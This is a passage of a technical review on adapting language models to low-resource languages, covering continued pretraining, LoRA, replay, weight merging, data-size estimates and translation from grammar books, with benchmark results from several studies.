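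The compute needed for this step varies widely. Tejaswi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 million tokens in about 18 hours on four A40 GPUs, or 72 GPU hours. GaMS3 took about 140,000 GPU hours on the European supercomputer LEONARDO, and its developers then finished the work on other machines.

### Does the choice of text matter more than the amount?

Khan and colleagues found that the type of text mattered more than the amount, at least for a small corpus. On an even mixture of formal and informal text, CroissantLLM scored 33.7 on regional expressions after 30 million tokens and 33.8 after 60 million. After 30 million tokens of formal text alone, it scored 35.7.

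They then removed one kind of text at a time and replaced it with more of the others. Removing older Québec literature lowered the model's score to 28.3, barely above where it had started. The score didn't change when they removed Wikipedia articles about Québec, which made up a larger share of the corpus. Khan and colleagues suggest that the literature contains more of the expressions that the test covers. If so, the result reflects the choice of test as much as the value of literary text in general. Still, it gives a project with little text a good reason to check what each source contributes before collecting more.

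### Updating all the weights or only some

The simplest way to run continued pretraining is to update every weight, as the Jais team did. The alternative is to freeze most of the model and train a small part. The most popular method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a weight matrix W as it is and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many as W. After training, developers can add the correction to W, so the finished model runs as fast as before.

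LoRA saves a lot of memory because it updates few weights, and training software stores several extra values for each weight it updates. It saves much less computation. Freezing a weight only avoids calculating how that weight should change, which takes 2 of the 6 FLOP per weight per token. This reduces computation from 6 FLOP to 4, a factor of 1.5, and Tejaswi and colleagues measured the same saving. They also found that LoRA gave much worse results than updating all the weights, so they used full updates in all their main experiments.

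Yong and colleagues found the opposite with BLOOM models above 3 billion parameters, where adapters did better than continued pretraining of the whole model. Their small corpus may explain the difference, because changing every weight in a large model using so little text can do more harm than good.

Yamaguchi and colleagues had even less text, and they got the best results by training only the embeddings, the output layer, and the two lowest and two highest layers of the network. Llama 2 scored 14 for translation into Burmese with this method, compared with 4 when LoRA was applied throughout the network. The scores are on chrF, a character-overlap scale that runs to 100. The result fits evidence that the first and last layers do most of the language-specific processing, while the middle layers share features between languages. Cutting the text into passages of 512 tokens instead of 2,048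 also raised scores by up to 9 points, because the model then made more updates from the same text.

Where the small modules go matters too. Kunz (2024), in *Train More Parameters But Mind Their Placement*, adapted an instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 12.5 million tokens of Icelandic and tested it on news summarisation. LoRA worked better in each layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, than in the attention part, and larger modules worked better than small ones. The best version raised the score from 53.4 to 65.6 on a measure of similarity to a reference summary. Including one example summary in the prompt raised the unadapted model's score almost as much, to 64.7.

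Some versions also damaged the model's ability to use examples in the prompt. With five examples, the unadapted model scored 64.0, while one with small LoRA modules in its attention layers scored 55.4. Restricting the modules to the last two layers raised the score to 65.4. Kunz suspects that the short passages used in training caused the damage.

Full updates look like the better choice with hundreds of millions of tokens or more, and partial updates with a few million. None of these studies compared the methods over a wide range of corpus sizes, so nobody knows how much text it takes for full updates to become the better choice. The amount probably depends on the size of the model.

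### Mixing in replay

Training a model on one language tends to weaken its other abilities. After Tejaswi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Hindi without replay, its accuracy on an English test of facts fell from 73% to 62%, although its scores on two of the four English tests improved slightly.

Leaving out English can also harm performance in the target language, so even a developer who only wants a good Hindi model has a reason to include it. *Jais 3* gives this as a reason for using replay, citing Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), which compared continued pretraining with and without English text. Models trained without English could lose some of their capacity for in-context learning (working out a task from a few examples in the prompt). They also did worse on tasks in the target language, even though their perplexity on text in that language was similar to that of models trained with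 English.

A plausible reason is that predicting the next word of an ordinary article rarely requires working out a new task. A model can keep improving at next-word prediction while it gets worse at working out new tasks. Perplexity measures only next-word prediction, so anyone monitoring a training run by perplexity alone would miss the damage.

GaMS3 may have a mild form of the same problem, even though more than a quarter of its main-stage text was English. It beat or matched Gemma 3 12B on most Slovene benchmarks, but scored clearly lower on school mathematics (69% against 74%) and on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. These were the only benchmarks in the suite that put worked examples in the prompt. Vreš and colleagues think the examples probably caused the lower scores, and plan to add longer inputs and tasks of this kind to the training data.

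The Québec study shows how hard such losses can be to interpret. *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Khan, Saidani and colleagues, 2025) had trained models on Québec French with no replay and reported only minimal losses in standard French. In the later, more controlled experiments, CroissantLLM's score on French yes-or-no reading questions fell from 56 to about 40, whichever mixture of text it had trained on. The score was macro-F1, the average of separate scores for "yes" and "no". On a test with equal numbers of each, a model that always gives the same answer scores 33. The drop could therefore mean the model understood less, or that it had developed a strong preference for one answer. The test also had only 178 questions.

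Replay requires extra computation. If a quarter of the tokens are replay, the run is a third longer than with the new text alone. The Jais team tried 10%, 25% and 50% replay and judged that 25% gave the best balance between learning Arabic and keeping what the base model knew. The best share may be different for other languages or base models.

The ideal replay text is the base model's own training data, which K2 Horizon's developers had published. Most developers of open models don't publish theirs, so outsiders need a substitute. Vreš and colleagues used English datasets from the chip maker NVIDIA. Reused text can also cause problems. The Jais team deleted about 790,000 conversations from its replay data because the assistant's side mentioned another AI model by name, and training on them might have taught Jais to misidentify itself.

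Replay may be unnecessary when there is very little new text. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained models on 30,000 sentences, and those that kept the old tokenizer lost at most 2 points on English tests. Models with an extended vocabulary lost far more, an average of 19 points for Llama 3.

### Restoring instruction following by tuning

The direct way to make an adapted model follow instructions is to tune it on example dialogues. Few exist in Slovene, so Vreš and colleagues had commercial models write many and translated others from English. They kept about a fifth of their chat examples in English because an earlier version of the model had answered English questions in Slovene.

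The choice of tuning examples can matter a great deal. Two earlier 9-billion-parameter GaMS models differed only in their tuning data, yet one ranked among the worst models and the other among the best in a public arena where Slovene speakers compare anonymous answers. GaMS3 won 61% of its decided comparisons there, against 43% for Gemma 3 12B. GaMS3 had only 95 votes, so its true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Its Slovene read slightly more like machine translation than that of the two best earlier GaMS models, and its developers blame translated training text.

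The Jais team used far more data, 22.2 million examples, and a quarter of the tokens were again replay. This tuning left the models prone to endless repetition, but a short extra round of training cut the rate from 13.8% to 1.2%. The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics, code and Arabic grammar.

### Restoring it by weight arithmetic

For many languages, hardly any dialogues exist. One large multilingual collection has only 472 hand-written examples in Burmese. But developers often publish a model both before and after instruction tuning, and the difference between the two sets of weights is a record of what the tuning changed. Anyone can add that difference to an adapted model:

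M = G_PT + α(G_IT − G_PT) + β(E − G_PT)

G_PT is the original pretrained model, G_IT is the developer's instruction-tuned version, and E is the pretrained model after further training on the target language. Each symbol stands for all of a model's weights, and the formula applies to each weight separately. The first bracket is the change from instruction tuning, and the second is the change from learning the language. The numbers α and β set how much of each change to include. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives G_IT, and setting α = 0 and β = 1 gives E.

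This arithmetic requires no training, only some tests to choose α and β. It works to the extent that the two changes don't interfere with each other, which is not guaranteed. All three models need matching sets of weights. If E has an extended vocabulary, its new tokens have no counterpart in the other two models, so its embeddings need separate treatment.

Setting both α and β to 1 gives the chat vector method. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024) compares it with a method the paper introduces, ElChat, which doesn't need the pretrained version. This is useful because some developers, including Microsoft with Phi-4, release only the chat model. ElChat trains the chat model directly on raw text, then blends the result with the original chat model, layer by layer. With a linear blend, the result is G_IT + aΔ, where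 Δ is the change from training on the raw text and a is between 0 and 1. This keeps all of the instruction tuning but only part of what the model learned from the new text. ElChat also restores the original embeddings of the special tokens that mark the start and end of each speaker's turn.

The researchers tested both methods on seven languages, including Amharic, Burmese and Telugu, using up to 250,000 documents in each. With Llama 3.1 8B, ElChat followed 47% of the instructions in an English test, and the chat vector 38%. Without the restored tokens, ElChat's score fell to 39%, so those few embeddings accounted for much of its advantage. ElChat solved 41% of school mathematics problems in Telugu, the chat vector 24% and the original chat model 12%. The chat vector did better in one case, solving 60% of the Bengali problems with Qwen2.5 7B to ElChat's 46%.

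ElChat can also repair some of the damage from extending a vocabulary. When Yamaguchi and colleagues applied it to the Gemma 2 model whose Burmese reading score had dropped to 32%, the score rose to 64%, close to the original 67%.

Both methods cause some losses, and ElChat's models still followed English instructions less reliably than the original chat models. Most of the tests of instruction following were in English, because almost no good tests exist in these languages. The main exception is a set of mathematics problems in Bengali and Telugu. These come with worked examples and have a single correct answer, so they are weak evidence of how well a merged model would handle an ordinary request in Burmese or Amharic.

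## How much text does it take?

With a good multilingual base model, about 100 million tokens of text in the target language can clearly improve translation and scores on simple tests. At two tokens per word, that is 50 million words, or 500 books of 100,000 words each. Projects with billions of tokens have had better results, but only partly because they used more text. The choice of base model and the quality of the text can each matter more than having ten times as much text.

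### The 100-million-token estimate

In 2022, Yong and colleagues adapted a 3-billion-parameter BLOOM model to Russian and Turkish, using 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples of web text in each language. The Russian sets contained about 1.4 million, 14 million and 140 million tokens, and the Turkish sets about two thirds as many.

More text generally gave better scores. With fewer than 100,000 samples, the adapted model did worse than the original on some tests, including Russian XNLI and Turkish XCOPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event. But the amount of text made little difference to scores on the Russian tests of working out what a pronoun refers to and choosing the right ending for a story.

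Yong and colleagues concluded that effective adaptation takes around 100 million tokens. But they tried nothing between roughly 10 million and 100 million, so the minimum could be much lower. Repetition may also have hurt results with the smaller datasets. The standard training run covered 204 million tokens, and the researchers saved a candidate version of the model after each fifth of the run. Even the first saved version would have gone through the smallest Russian dataset about 30 times, so a shorter run might have done less harm.

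### Sorting languages by their text

Zamir and colleagues use the amount of available text to choose a method. They counted the words in FineWeb2, a cleaned collection of web text in more than 1,000 languages, and divided the languages into four tiers.

| Tier | Words of web text | Suggested method |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely low | Up to 5 million | Translate requests into English for an existing model |
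| Low | 5 million to 2 billion | Continued pretraining, then instruction tuning |
| Middle | 2 billion to 100 billion | Instruction tuning or other light adaptation |
| High | More than 100 billion | The same, though models already support these languages well |

They describe the boundaries as rough guides. A language at the top of the low tier has 400 times as much text as one at the bottom. Five million words is probably 10 million to 20 million tokens, about the amount that made BLOOM worse on some tests. Chichewa and Māori belong to this tier, but Zamir and colleagues had far more than 5 million words of each, so their results are weak evidence about languages near the bottom. For the tier below, they tested translation instead, with a system for Inuktitut.

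### The Chichewa and Māori experiments

The training mixtures contained about 433 million tokens for Chichewa and 745 million for Māori. A third of each was web text in the target language, a third was educational web pages machine-translated into it from English, and a third was English text. That makes about 144 million tokens of Chichewa web text and 248 million of Māori.

Before the web text was used for training, OpenAI's GPT-5 rewrote it to correct errors and make it clearer, with instructions to produce 100% to 140% of the original length. Even the "real" text is therefore partly synthetic.

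The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 before and after continued pretraining, with the unadapted model's English scores for comparison. An asterisk marks tests that professionals translated. Microsoft's Azure Translator produced the Chichewa and Māori versions of the other nine. (It also translated a tenth, TruthfulQA, which Zamir and colleagues used only for their chat models.)

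| Test | Guessing | Chichewa | Māori | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School and professional subjects (Global MMLU-Lite)* | 25 | 50.8 → 55.3 | 39.0 → 45.5 | 66.8 |
| Easier science questions (ARC-Easy) | 25 | 30.2 → 48.5 | 26.5 → 43.7 | 81.8 |
| Harder science questions (ARC-Hard) | 25 | 27.1 → 40.6 | 21.1 → 32.2 | 58.4 |
| School mathematics (MGSM) | 0 | 17.2 → 31.6 | 14.0 → 24.0 | 46.4 |
| Cause and effect (XCOPA) | 50 | 57.2 → 70.0 | 52.8 → 60.6 | 88.0 |
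| Story endings (XStoryCloze) | 50 | 54.4 → 66.0 | 51.8 → 63.3 | 80.1 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 50 | 54.6 → 63.7 | 54.3 → 61.9 | 79.7 |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 25 | 33.5 → 47.3 | 28.7 → 37.8 | 77.7 |
| Inference (XNLI) | 33 | 37.8 → 40.3 | 35.0 → 44.6 | 51.0 |
| Pronouns (XWinograd) | 50 | 54.8 → 68.3 | 52.8 → 59.7 | 69.5 |
| Reading (Belebele)* | 25 | 38.2 → 45.4 | 34.4 → 47.8 | 79.2 |
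| Translation into English (chrF++)* | – | 40.4 → 48.0 | 37.3 → 49.8 | – |
| Translation from English (chrF++)* | – | 23.2 → 48.7 | 21.1 → 49.6 | – |
| **Average** | – | 39.95 → 51.82 | 36.07 → 47.72 | – |

Translation from English improved most, with scores more than doubling in both languages. That gain accounts for about a sixth of the rise in the Chichewa average. XNLI scores rose only 2.5 points in Chichewa but almost 10 in Māori, so the test can detect improvement. One possible reason for the small Chichewa gain is that the Chichewa version of the test was poorly machine-translated. Scores on the exam in school and professional subjects also rose only modestly in both languages. The exam tests a lot of factual knowledge, and a few hundred million tokens of general web text can add only a limited amount of it.

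Eleven of the tests exist in both Chichewa and English. Before adaptation, the model averaged 41 on the Chichewa versions and 71 on the English ones. Afterwards, it averaged 52 and 70. Continued pretraining had narrowed the gap between the two languages from about 30 points to about 18.

Turning the result into a chat model took another, similar amount of text. The instruction-tuning set for Chichewa contained 439 million tokens, more than half of them machine-translated into Chichewa. Only 688 of its 720,000 examples came from a collection that Chichewa speakers wrote by hand. After weight merging, the 4-billion-parameter chat model averaged 50.9 on the Chichewa tests, compared with 36.9 for Google's chat version of the same size.

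### Which part of the text did the work?

To separate the effects of the ingredients, Zamir and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on four versions of the Chichewa mixture.

| Training text | Chichewa average | English average |
|---|---|---|
| None (the unadapted model) | 39.95 | 65.17 |
| Chichewa web text | 48.77 | 64.58 |
| Chichewa web text, rewritten by GPT-5 | 49.44 | 65.24 |
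| Rewritten Chichewa, plus English | 49.60 | 65.37 |
| Rewritten Chichewa, plus English and machine-translated Chichewa | 51.82 | 65.29 |

The unedited web text alone produced three quarters of the total gain. Judging by the length of the rewritten version, the text probably contained 100 to 150 million tokens, close to the amount Yong and colleagues had recommended. Rewriting it added only 0.7 points. Adding English made almost no difference to either average, and the model trained on Chichewa alone had lost less than a point in English.

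Machine-translated text added 2.2 points. It also doubled the amount of Chichewa text, so the gain may come partly from having more text. Easier science questions and mathematics improved most, by about 6 points each, which makes sense because the text was translated from educational web pages.

These results also help address the concern that training on translated text inflates scores on translated tests. That concern is serious here because Azure Translator produced both the translated training text and nine of the tests. On those nine, the model trained only on unedited web text achieved 70% of the full mixture's gain. Adding the translated text raised their scores by an average of 2.5 points, and scores on the four professionally translated tests by 1.7. Shared quirks of translation may explain some of that difference, but they can't explain most of the improvement on the nine tests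 unless the web text was itself full of machine translation.

The training method mattered as much as the mixture. Zamir and colleagues got a Chichewa average of 43.6 when they trained on the full mixture using LoRA with a rank of 64. The average rose to 49.6 with a rank of 512 and to 51.8 when they updated every weight. A project that uses low-rank LoRA to save memory could lose more points than it would by leaving out all the translated text.

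### What the base model contributes

All of these models had already trained on other languages. When Yong and colleagues instead gave BLOOM random weights and trained it on Russian in the same way, it scored no better than guessing on XNLI, so the adapted model's success on that test depended on the earlier training.

The quality of that earlier training matters too. In *SambaLingo*, Csaki, Li and colleagues (2024) adapted the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to nine languages, including Arabic, Hungarian and Thai. For Hungarian, they also adapted GPT-13B, which had nearly twice as many parameters but had trained on much less text and did worse on English tests. GPT-13B scored 37.9 on chrF when translating into Hungarian, against 53.7 for Llama 2.

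A model that has already seen the target language can need much less new text. In *EstLLM*, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) compared two 8-billion-parameter base models on Estonian. Llama 3.1's original training text was mostly English, while about 40% of Apertus's was in other languages. They then trained each model on about another 48 billion tokens. The main mixture contained 8.6 billion tokens of Estonian, along with English, mathematics, code and instructions.

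| Model (Dorkin and colleagues) | Average on eight Estonian tests |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unadapted | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on Estonian alone | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the full mixture | 69.5 |
| Apertus 8B, unadapted | 63.6 |
| Apertus 8B, trained on the full mixture | 68.0 |

Without any adaptation, Apertus scored almost as well as the Llama model that had trained on Estonian alone. By that comparison, Apertus's broader original training helped it about as much as 8.6 billion tokens of Estonian helped Llama.

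The head start disappeared after training on the full mixture. Llama finished slightly ahead on the tests, and when Dorkin and colleagues had Estonian speakers compare the finished chat models, the speakers preferred the one based on Llama. Llama had also been the stronger base model in English, so general ability may be a better guide to the final result than prior exposure when billions of tokens are available. Prior exposure probably matters much more with only 100 million tokens, because less new text does less to make up for a lack of it.

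Even at four tokens per word, Estonian's 8.6 billion tokens come to more than 2 billion words, which would put it in the middle tier, where Zamir and colleagues expect light adaptation to be enough. That seems reasonable for Apertus, which gained 4.4 points from continued pretraining, but it underestimates the benefit for Llama, which gained 15.5.

The other text in the mixture may have helped as well. The model trained on Estonian alone scored more than 5 points lower than the one also trained on English, mathematics, code and instructions, but it trained on far fewer tokens in total, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the added text. The Estonian-only model scored 34.3 BLEU when translating into Estonian, better than the 28.1 of the model trained on the full mixture. When translating into English, it scored only 18.1, compared with 33.7 for the unadapted Llama.

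### Do larger models need less text?

Csaki and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained on 40 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter version trained on 4 billion, so the two runs took about the same compute. Three quarters of the text was in the target language and the rest was in English.

| Model and training tokens | Into Arabic | Arabic reading | Into Hungarian | Hungarian reading |
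|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 53.7 | 29% | 52.7 | 33% |
| 70 billion parameters, 4 billion tokens | 54.3 | 78% | 58.8 | 82% |

The translation columns use chrF and the reading columns use Belebele. The larger model translated at least as well with a tenth of the text. It also scored far higher on reading, where the smaller model was barely above chance. But the larger model could probably process a good deal of Arabic and Hungarian before adaptation, so its scores can't be attributed entirely to the 4 billion tokens. On Arabic XNLI, both models still scored at about chance.

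Zamir and colleagues trained three sizes of Gemma 3 on the same text, and the middle size gained the most. The Chichewa average rose by 7.2 points for the 1-billion-parameter model, 11.9 for the 4-billion and 6.6 for the 12-billion. Māori followed the same pattern. The smallest model stayed at chance on the subject exam, as it did on reading. The largest had less room to improve, since it started at 50.7, about where the 4-billion-parameter model finished after training.

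For someone with little text, a larger base model may be the easiest way to get a better result. Without adaptation, the 12-billion-parameter model was much better at reading Chichewa than the adapted 4-billion-parameter one. Adapting the larger model improves it further. Its chat version was on par with GPT-4o when judged by GPT-5-chat, while the 4-billion-parameter chat model, trained on the same text, won only 30% of its comparisons with GPT-4o.

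### Can better text replace more text?

A Llama 2 model trained on a small selection of Portuguese text did better than one trained on the whole corpus the selection came from. In *Curió-Edu 7B*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) adapted the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose original training text was only 0.05% Portuguese. They trained one version on 100 billion tokens of cleaned web text, and another on only the pages that a classifier had rated as educational or related to science and technology. Those pages came to about 10 billion tokens, and the second version trained on them twice.

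The researchers repeated the experiment with TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. They tested the models on PoETa V2, a set of more than 40 Portuguese tasks. Scores are adjusted so that guessing earns about 0 and a perfect result earns 100.

| Portuguese training text | Tokens processed | 7 billion parameters | 1.1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 29.2 | 10.1 |
| Random sample | 20 billion | 32.9 | 13.0 |
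| Unselected text | 100 billion | 34.6 | 14.4 |
| Selected text, two passes | 20 billion | 37.6 | 13.7 |

The larger model gained 8.4 points when trained on the selected tenth, compared with 5.4 when trained on all 100 billion tokens. It passed 32 points within its first 5 billion tokens of selected text, while the model trained on unselected text stopped improving after about 80 billion.

The model trained on selected text was 9 points ahead on general knowledge and 8 points ahead on exams, but the two models scored about the same on text understanding and common sense. The selected pages may have taught the model more school knowledge without improving its Portuguese. The smaller model did slightly better with all the text. Almeida and colleagues suggest that a small model has too little capacity to benefit from the richer text and may depend more on variety.

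Selection works only where there is text to spare. Keeping the best tenth of the Chichewa web text would leave about 14 million tokens. Rewriting poor text discards nothing, but it added less than a point in the Chichewa experiment.

Another option is to find a better source. In preliminary tests, Dorkin and colleagues got better results from the Estonian National Corpus than from FineWeb2. The corpus includes literature and academic writing as well as web pages. A second pass over the Estonian text brought only marginal gains on automatic tests, and people comparing the resulting models noticed no improvement. Another pass over billions of tokens is therefore probably a poor use of compute. It could be more worthwhile with 100 million tokens, because there is less text to learn from. Zamir and colleagues made four passes over their text but did not report a comparison with fewer.

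### How good does the result have to be?

The amount of text needed depends heavily on the goal. Translation improves quickly at first, then more slowly. In Chichewa, web text alone raised the score for translation from English from 23 to 45, and everything added afterwards brought it to 49. In Arabic, quadrupling the text from 10 billion to 40 billion tokens raised the score of Csaki and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model from 50.9 to 53.7.

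Reading comprehension is much less closely tied to the amount of training text. The same Arabic model scored 38% on Belebele after 10 billion tokens and 29% after 40 billion. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 45% in Chichewa after training on a mixture about a hundredth that size, though Gemma is a newer model and started at 38%. More text may do little to help a base model that can't already understand a paragraph in the new language fairly well.

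A good chat model needs instruction tuning as well as text. To build an Estonian chat model from Llama, Dorkin and colleagues used 766,000 instruction examples in addition to the 8.6 billion tokens of Estonian, then merged in the changes from Meta's instruction tuning. The finished model followed 61% of the instructions in a test translated into Estonian, compared with 38% for Meta's own chat version. This was still well below the 82% it followed in English. In a public arena like the Slovene one, its rating was statistically level with those of the best open models, including some with hundreds of billions of parameters.

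### The results side by side

The table lists how much text each study used and what the study achieved. The tests differ, so the size of a gain can be compared only between rows that share a test. The Arabic rows give only the scores after adaptation.

| Language | Base model | Training tokens | Result | What was tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | BLOOM 3B | 1.4 million, 14 million or 140 million | Worse than the unadapted model with the two smaller sets | Inference (XNLI) | Yong and colleagues |
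| Hindi | Llama 2 7B | About 200 million | 8.2 → 28.2 | Translation from English (BLEU) | Tejaswi and colleagues |
| Chichewa | Gemma 3 4B | 433 million, two thirds Chichewa, four passes | 39.95 → 51.82 | 12 tests, nine of them machine-translated | Zamir and colleagues |
| Māori | Gemma 3 4B | 745 million, two thirds Māori, four passes | 36.07 → 47.72 | The same 12 tests | Zamir and colleagues |
| Arabic | Llama 2 70B | 4 billion, three quarters Arabic | 78% | Reading (Belebele) | Csaki and colleagues |
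| Arabic | Llama 2 7B | 40 billion, three quarters Arabic | 29% | Reading (Belebele) | Csaki and colleagues |
| Estonian | Llama 3.1 8B | 48 billion, with 8.6 billion of Estonian in the main mixture | 54.0 → 69.5 | Eight Estonian tests | Dorkin and colleagues |
| Estonian | Apertus 8B | 49 billion, with the same Estonian text | 63.6 → 68.0 | The same eight tests | Dorkin and colleagues |
| Portuguese | Llama 2 7B | 10 billion, selected, two passes | 29.2 → 37.6 | More than 40 tasks (PoETa V2) | Almeida and colleagues |
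| Portuguese | Llama 2 7B | 100 billion, unselected | 29.2 → 34.6 | The same tasks | Almeida and colleagues |

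## What can be done when almost no text exists?

Zamir and colleagues write that directly adapting a model to a new language takes at least about 5 million words of web text, and that a model trained on less produces unintelligible output. They report no experiment testing this figure, so it is a judgement, but results from smaller corpora support it. The limit matters both to people who want to add a small language and to communities that would rather keep their texts out of AI training.

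Yong and colleagues had only 30,000 sentences for Guarani. Only the larger BLOOM models improved, and they still performed poorly.

Kalamang, a Papuan language with "virtually no web presence" according to *Cartridges* (2025), is a more extreme case. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) used LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,200 Kalamang sentences with English translations. The model scored 18.5 chrF++ when translating into Kalamang, slightly below the 18.9 scored by a program that replaced each English word with the closest dictionary match.

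The limit is not sharp. Kunz clearly improved a model's news summaries with 12.5 million tokens of Icelandic, probably close to 5 million words, though that model could already process some Icelandic. For languages that have less text or that the model initially handles less well, researchers have tried four other methods.

| Method | What must already exist | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Small added modules | Web text (up to 1 GB in the tests) and several hundred labelled examples | Sorting text and finding names |
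| Reference materials in the prompt | A dictionary and several hundred translated sentences | Rough translation of simple sentences |
| Translation through English | A working translator, or enough translated text to train one | Better answers to multiple-choice questions |
| Speech recognition from examples | A writing system and a few transcribed recordings | Usable transcripts |

### Small modules for sorting text

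In *small Models, BIG Impact*, Gurgurov, Vykopal and colleagues (2025) adapted mBERT and XLM-R, two small multilingual models with fewer than 300 million parameters each, to 30 languages. Both models fill in hidden words, so neither can hold a conversation.

The researchers froze each model and trained adapters either on up to 1 GB of web text per language or on simple sentences made from a few megabytes of ConceptNet, a database of common-sense relationships between words. They then trained a further module for each task on labelled examples in the target language, including 701 examples for sorting sentences into seven topics.

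The table shows XLM-R's average F1 scores with one type of adapter in the languages missing from its original training. F1 penalises both wrong and missed answers and has a maximum of 100.

| Extra training in the language | Topics | Names | Positive or negative opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 54.5 | 60.7 |
| ConceptNet | 33.6 | 51.0 | 59.5 |
| Web text | 51.4 | 55.6 | 65.9 |
| Web text and ConceptNet | – | 60.3 | – |
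| Web text, updating every weight | 57.3 | – | 68.2 |

Web text helped a lot with topics and somewhat with opinions. ConceptNet alone made all three scores slightly worse, so a few megabytes of facts can't replace ordinary text. It helped only with finding names, and only when combined with web text. In languages XLM-R had already been trained on, web text added at most 3 points.

Gurgurov and colleagues also found that their small models beat much larger ones. On topic classification, the adapted XLM-R averaged 80.8 and GPT-4 averaged 45.8. But GPT-4 had no labelled examples, so the result partly shows the value of labelling a few hundred sentences.

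The study also provides little evidence about languages below the 5-million-word limit. The researchers imitated scarcity by capping the data at 1 GB for languages that have plenty of text, such as Danish, Greek and Thai. At about six bytes per word, 1 GB is more than 150 million words.

### A grammar book in the prompt

A language with almost no web text may still have good reference books. More than half of the world's languages have both a grammar and a dictionary, according to an estimate Aycock and colleagues cite. Machine Translation from One Book, a 2024 benchmark by Tanzer and colleagues, tests whether a model can translate using only such materials. The prompt contains a Kalamang grammar of about 500 pages, a word list and about 375 translated sentences, followed by the sentence to translate.

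This doesn't change the model's weights, so every request has to include the materials again. *MiniMax-01* (2025) puts the full prompt at about 133,000 tokens. Translating even a short sentence therefore takes a lot of computation, unless the provider stores the results of processing the book and reuses them.

*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) lists the main chrF scores for translation into Kalamang. Tanzer and colleagues' best system scored 45.8, with a prompt they had to cut to fit the model. A human linguist who worked from the reference materials scored 57.0. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could fit the whole book in its prompt, scored 59.1. In Shaw and colleagues' own tests, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 58.2 with the book and 17.4 without any materials.

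Aycock and colleagues give several reasons not to conclude that these models matched a linguist. Each direction of the test had only 50 sentences, all short and easy. The linguist may have learned some Kalamang from the test. In Google's evaluation, the same linguist, who was not fluent in Kalamang, rated the model's translations alongside their own.

### Which part of the book helps?

Aycock and colleagues separated the book's example sentences and word pairs from its grammar explanations, then gave different parts to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than the one Google had tested. The scores below are in chrF++, so they aren't comparable with the chrF scores above.

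| Materials in the prompt | Length in words | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Book's sentence pairs, word list and the same 400 pairs | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |

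The examples make up less than a fifth of the book but worked as well as the whole book for translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher, but its explanations also contain Kalamang words. Aycock and colleagues found that scores rose with the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt, and that this could explain the gap. When they cleaned up the sentence pairs and added word-by-word glosses, the gap shrank to 0.7 points.

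A grammar book can make translation worse when the model already has some ability in the language. Gemini scored 26.6 for translation into Guarani with no materials and 22.2 with a whole grammar. With a few example sentences chosen for each word in the request, it scored 29.2.

Aycock and colleagues used the same Kalamang sentence pairs to train NLLB, a Meta translation model with 1.3 billion parameters that already covers about 200 languages. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, and 28.6 into English. Training took an hour on a single GPU. Llama had scored only 18.5 after training on the same pairs, so the choice of base model matters even more with so little text than it does with larger corpora.

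### Can newer models use the materials better?

Some of the 2026 results on Kalamang come from a method that trains small open models to use reference materials. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained models on four varieties of Romansh and seven other small languages, but not on Kalamang. For each sentence, the prompt contained matching dictionary entries, up to five similar sentences with translations and, where available, two passages of grammar. The model wrote several translations, a program scored them with chrF, and training made the higher-scoring ones more probable.

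The same kind of prompt raised Qwen3-4B's score for translation into Kalamang from 25.6 to 34.6, and Llama 3.2 3B's from 20.1 to 30.1. Both scores are still far below GPT-4.1's 58.2, though the prompts differed.

Ordinary training on correct translations worked less well. Across Kalamang and four other unfamiliar languages, Qwen averaged 18 before training, 27 after reinforcement learning and 9 after ordinary training. Ordinary training did better on the Romansh varieties. It seems to teach the model particular languages while weakening its ability to look things up.

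Šnajdr and colleagues also removed one kind of material at a time from both training and testing. The Kalamang score fell from 34.6 to 33.2 without grammar passages, to 27.3 without example sentences, and to 26.3 without the dictionary. These results, from a different method and different models, support Aycock and colleagues' finding.

Future Kalamang scores may be harder to trust, because the risk that a model has trained on the test grows as more people use the benchmark. *SIEVE* (2026) leaves out sample questions to avoid leaking them. GPT-4.1's low score without materials suggests that it had not memorised much of the test.

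### From textbook sentences to real ones

Shaw and colleagues tried the method on more realistic sentences in Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers, mostly in Nigeria and neighbouring countries, but very little digital text. They had a dictionary, a 373-page grammar and 2,001 sentence pairs taken from the grammar. They wrote new English sentences, some on everyday subjects and some on health and humanitarian aid, and asked native speakers to translate them.

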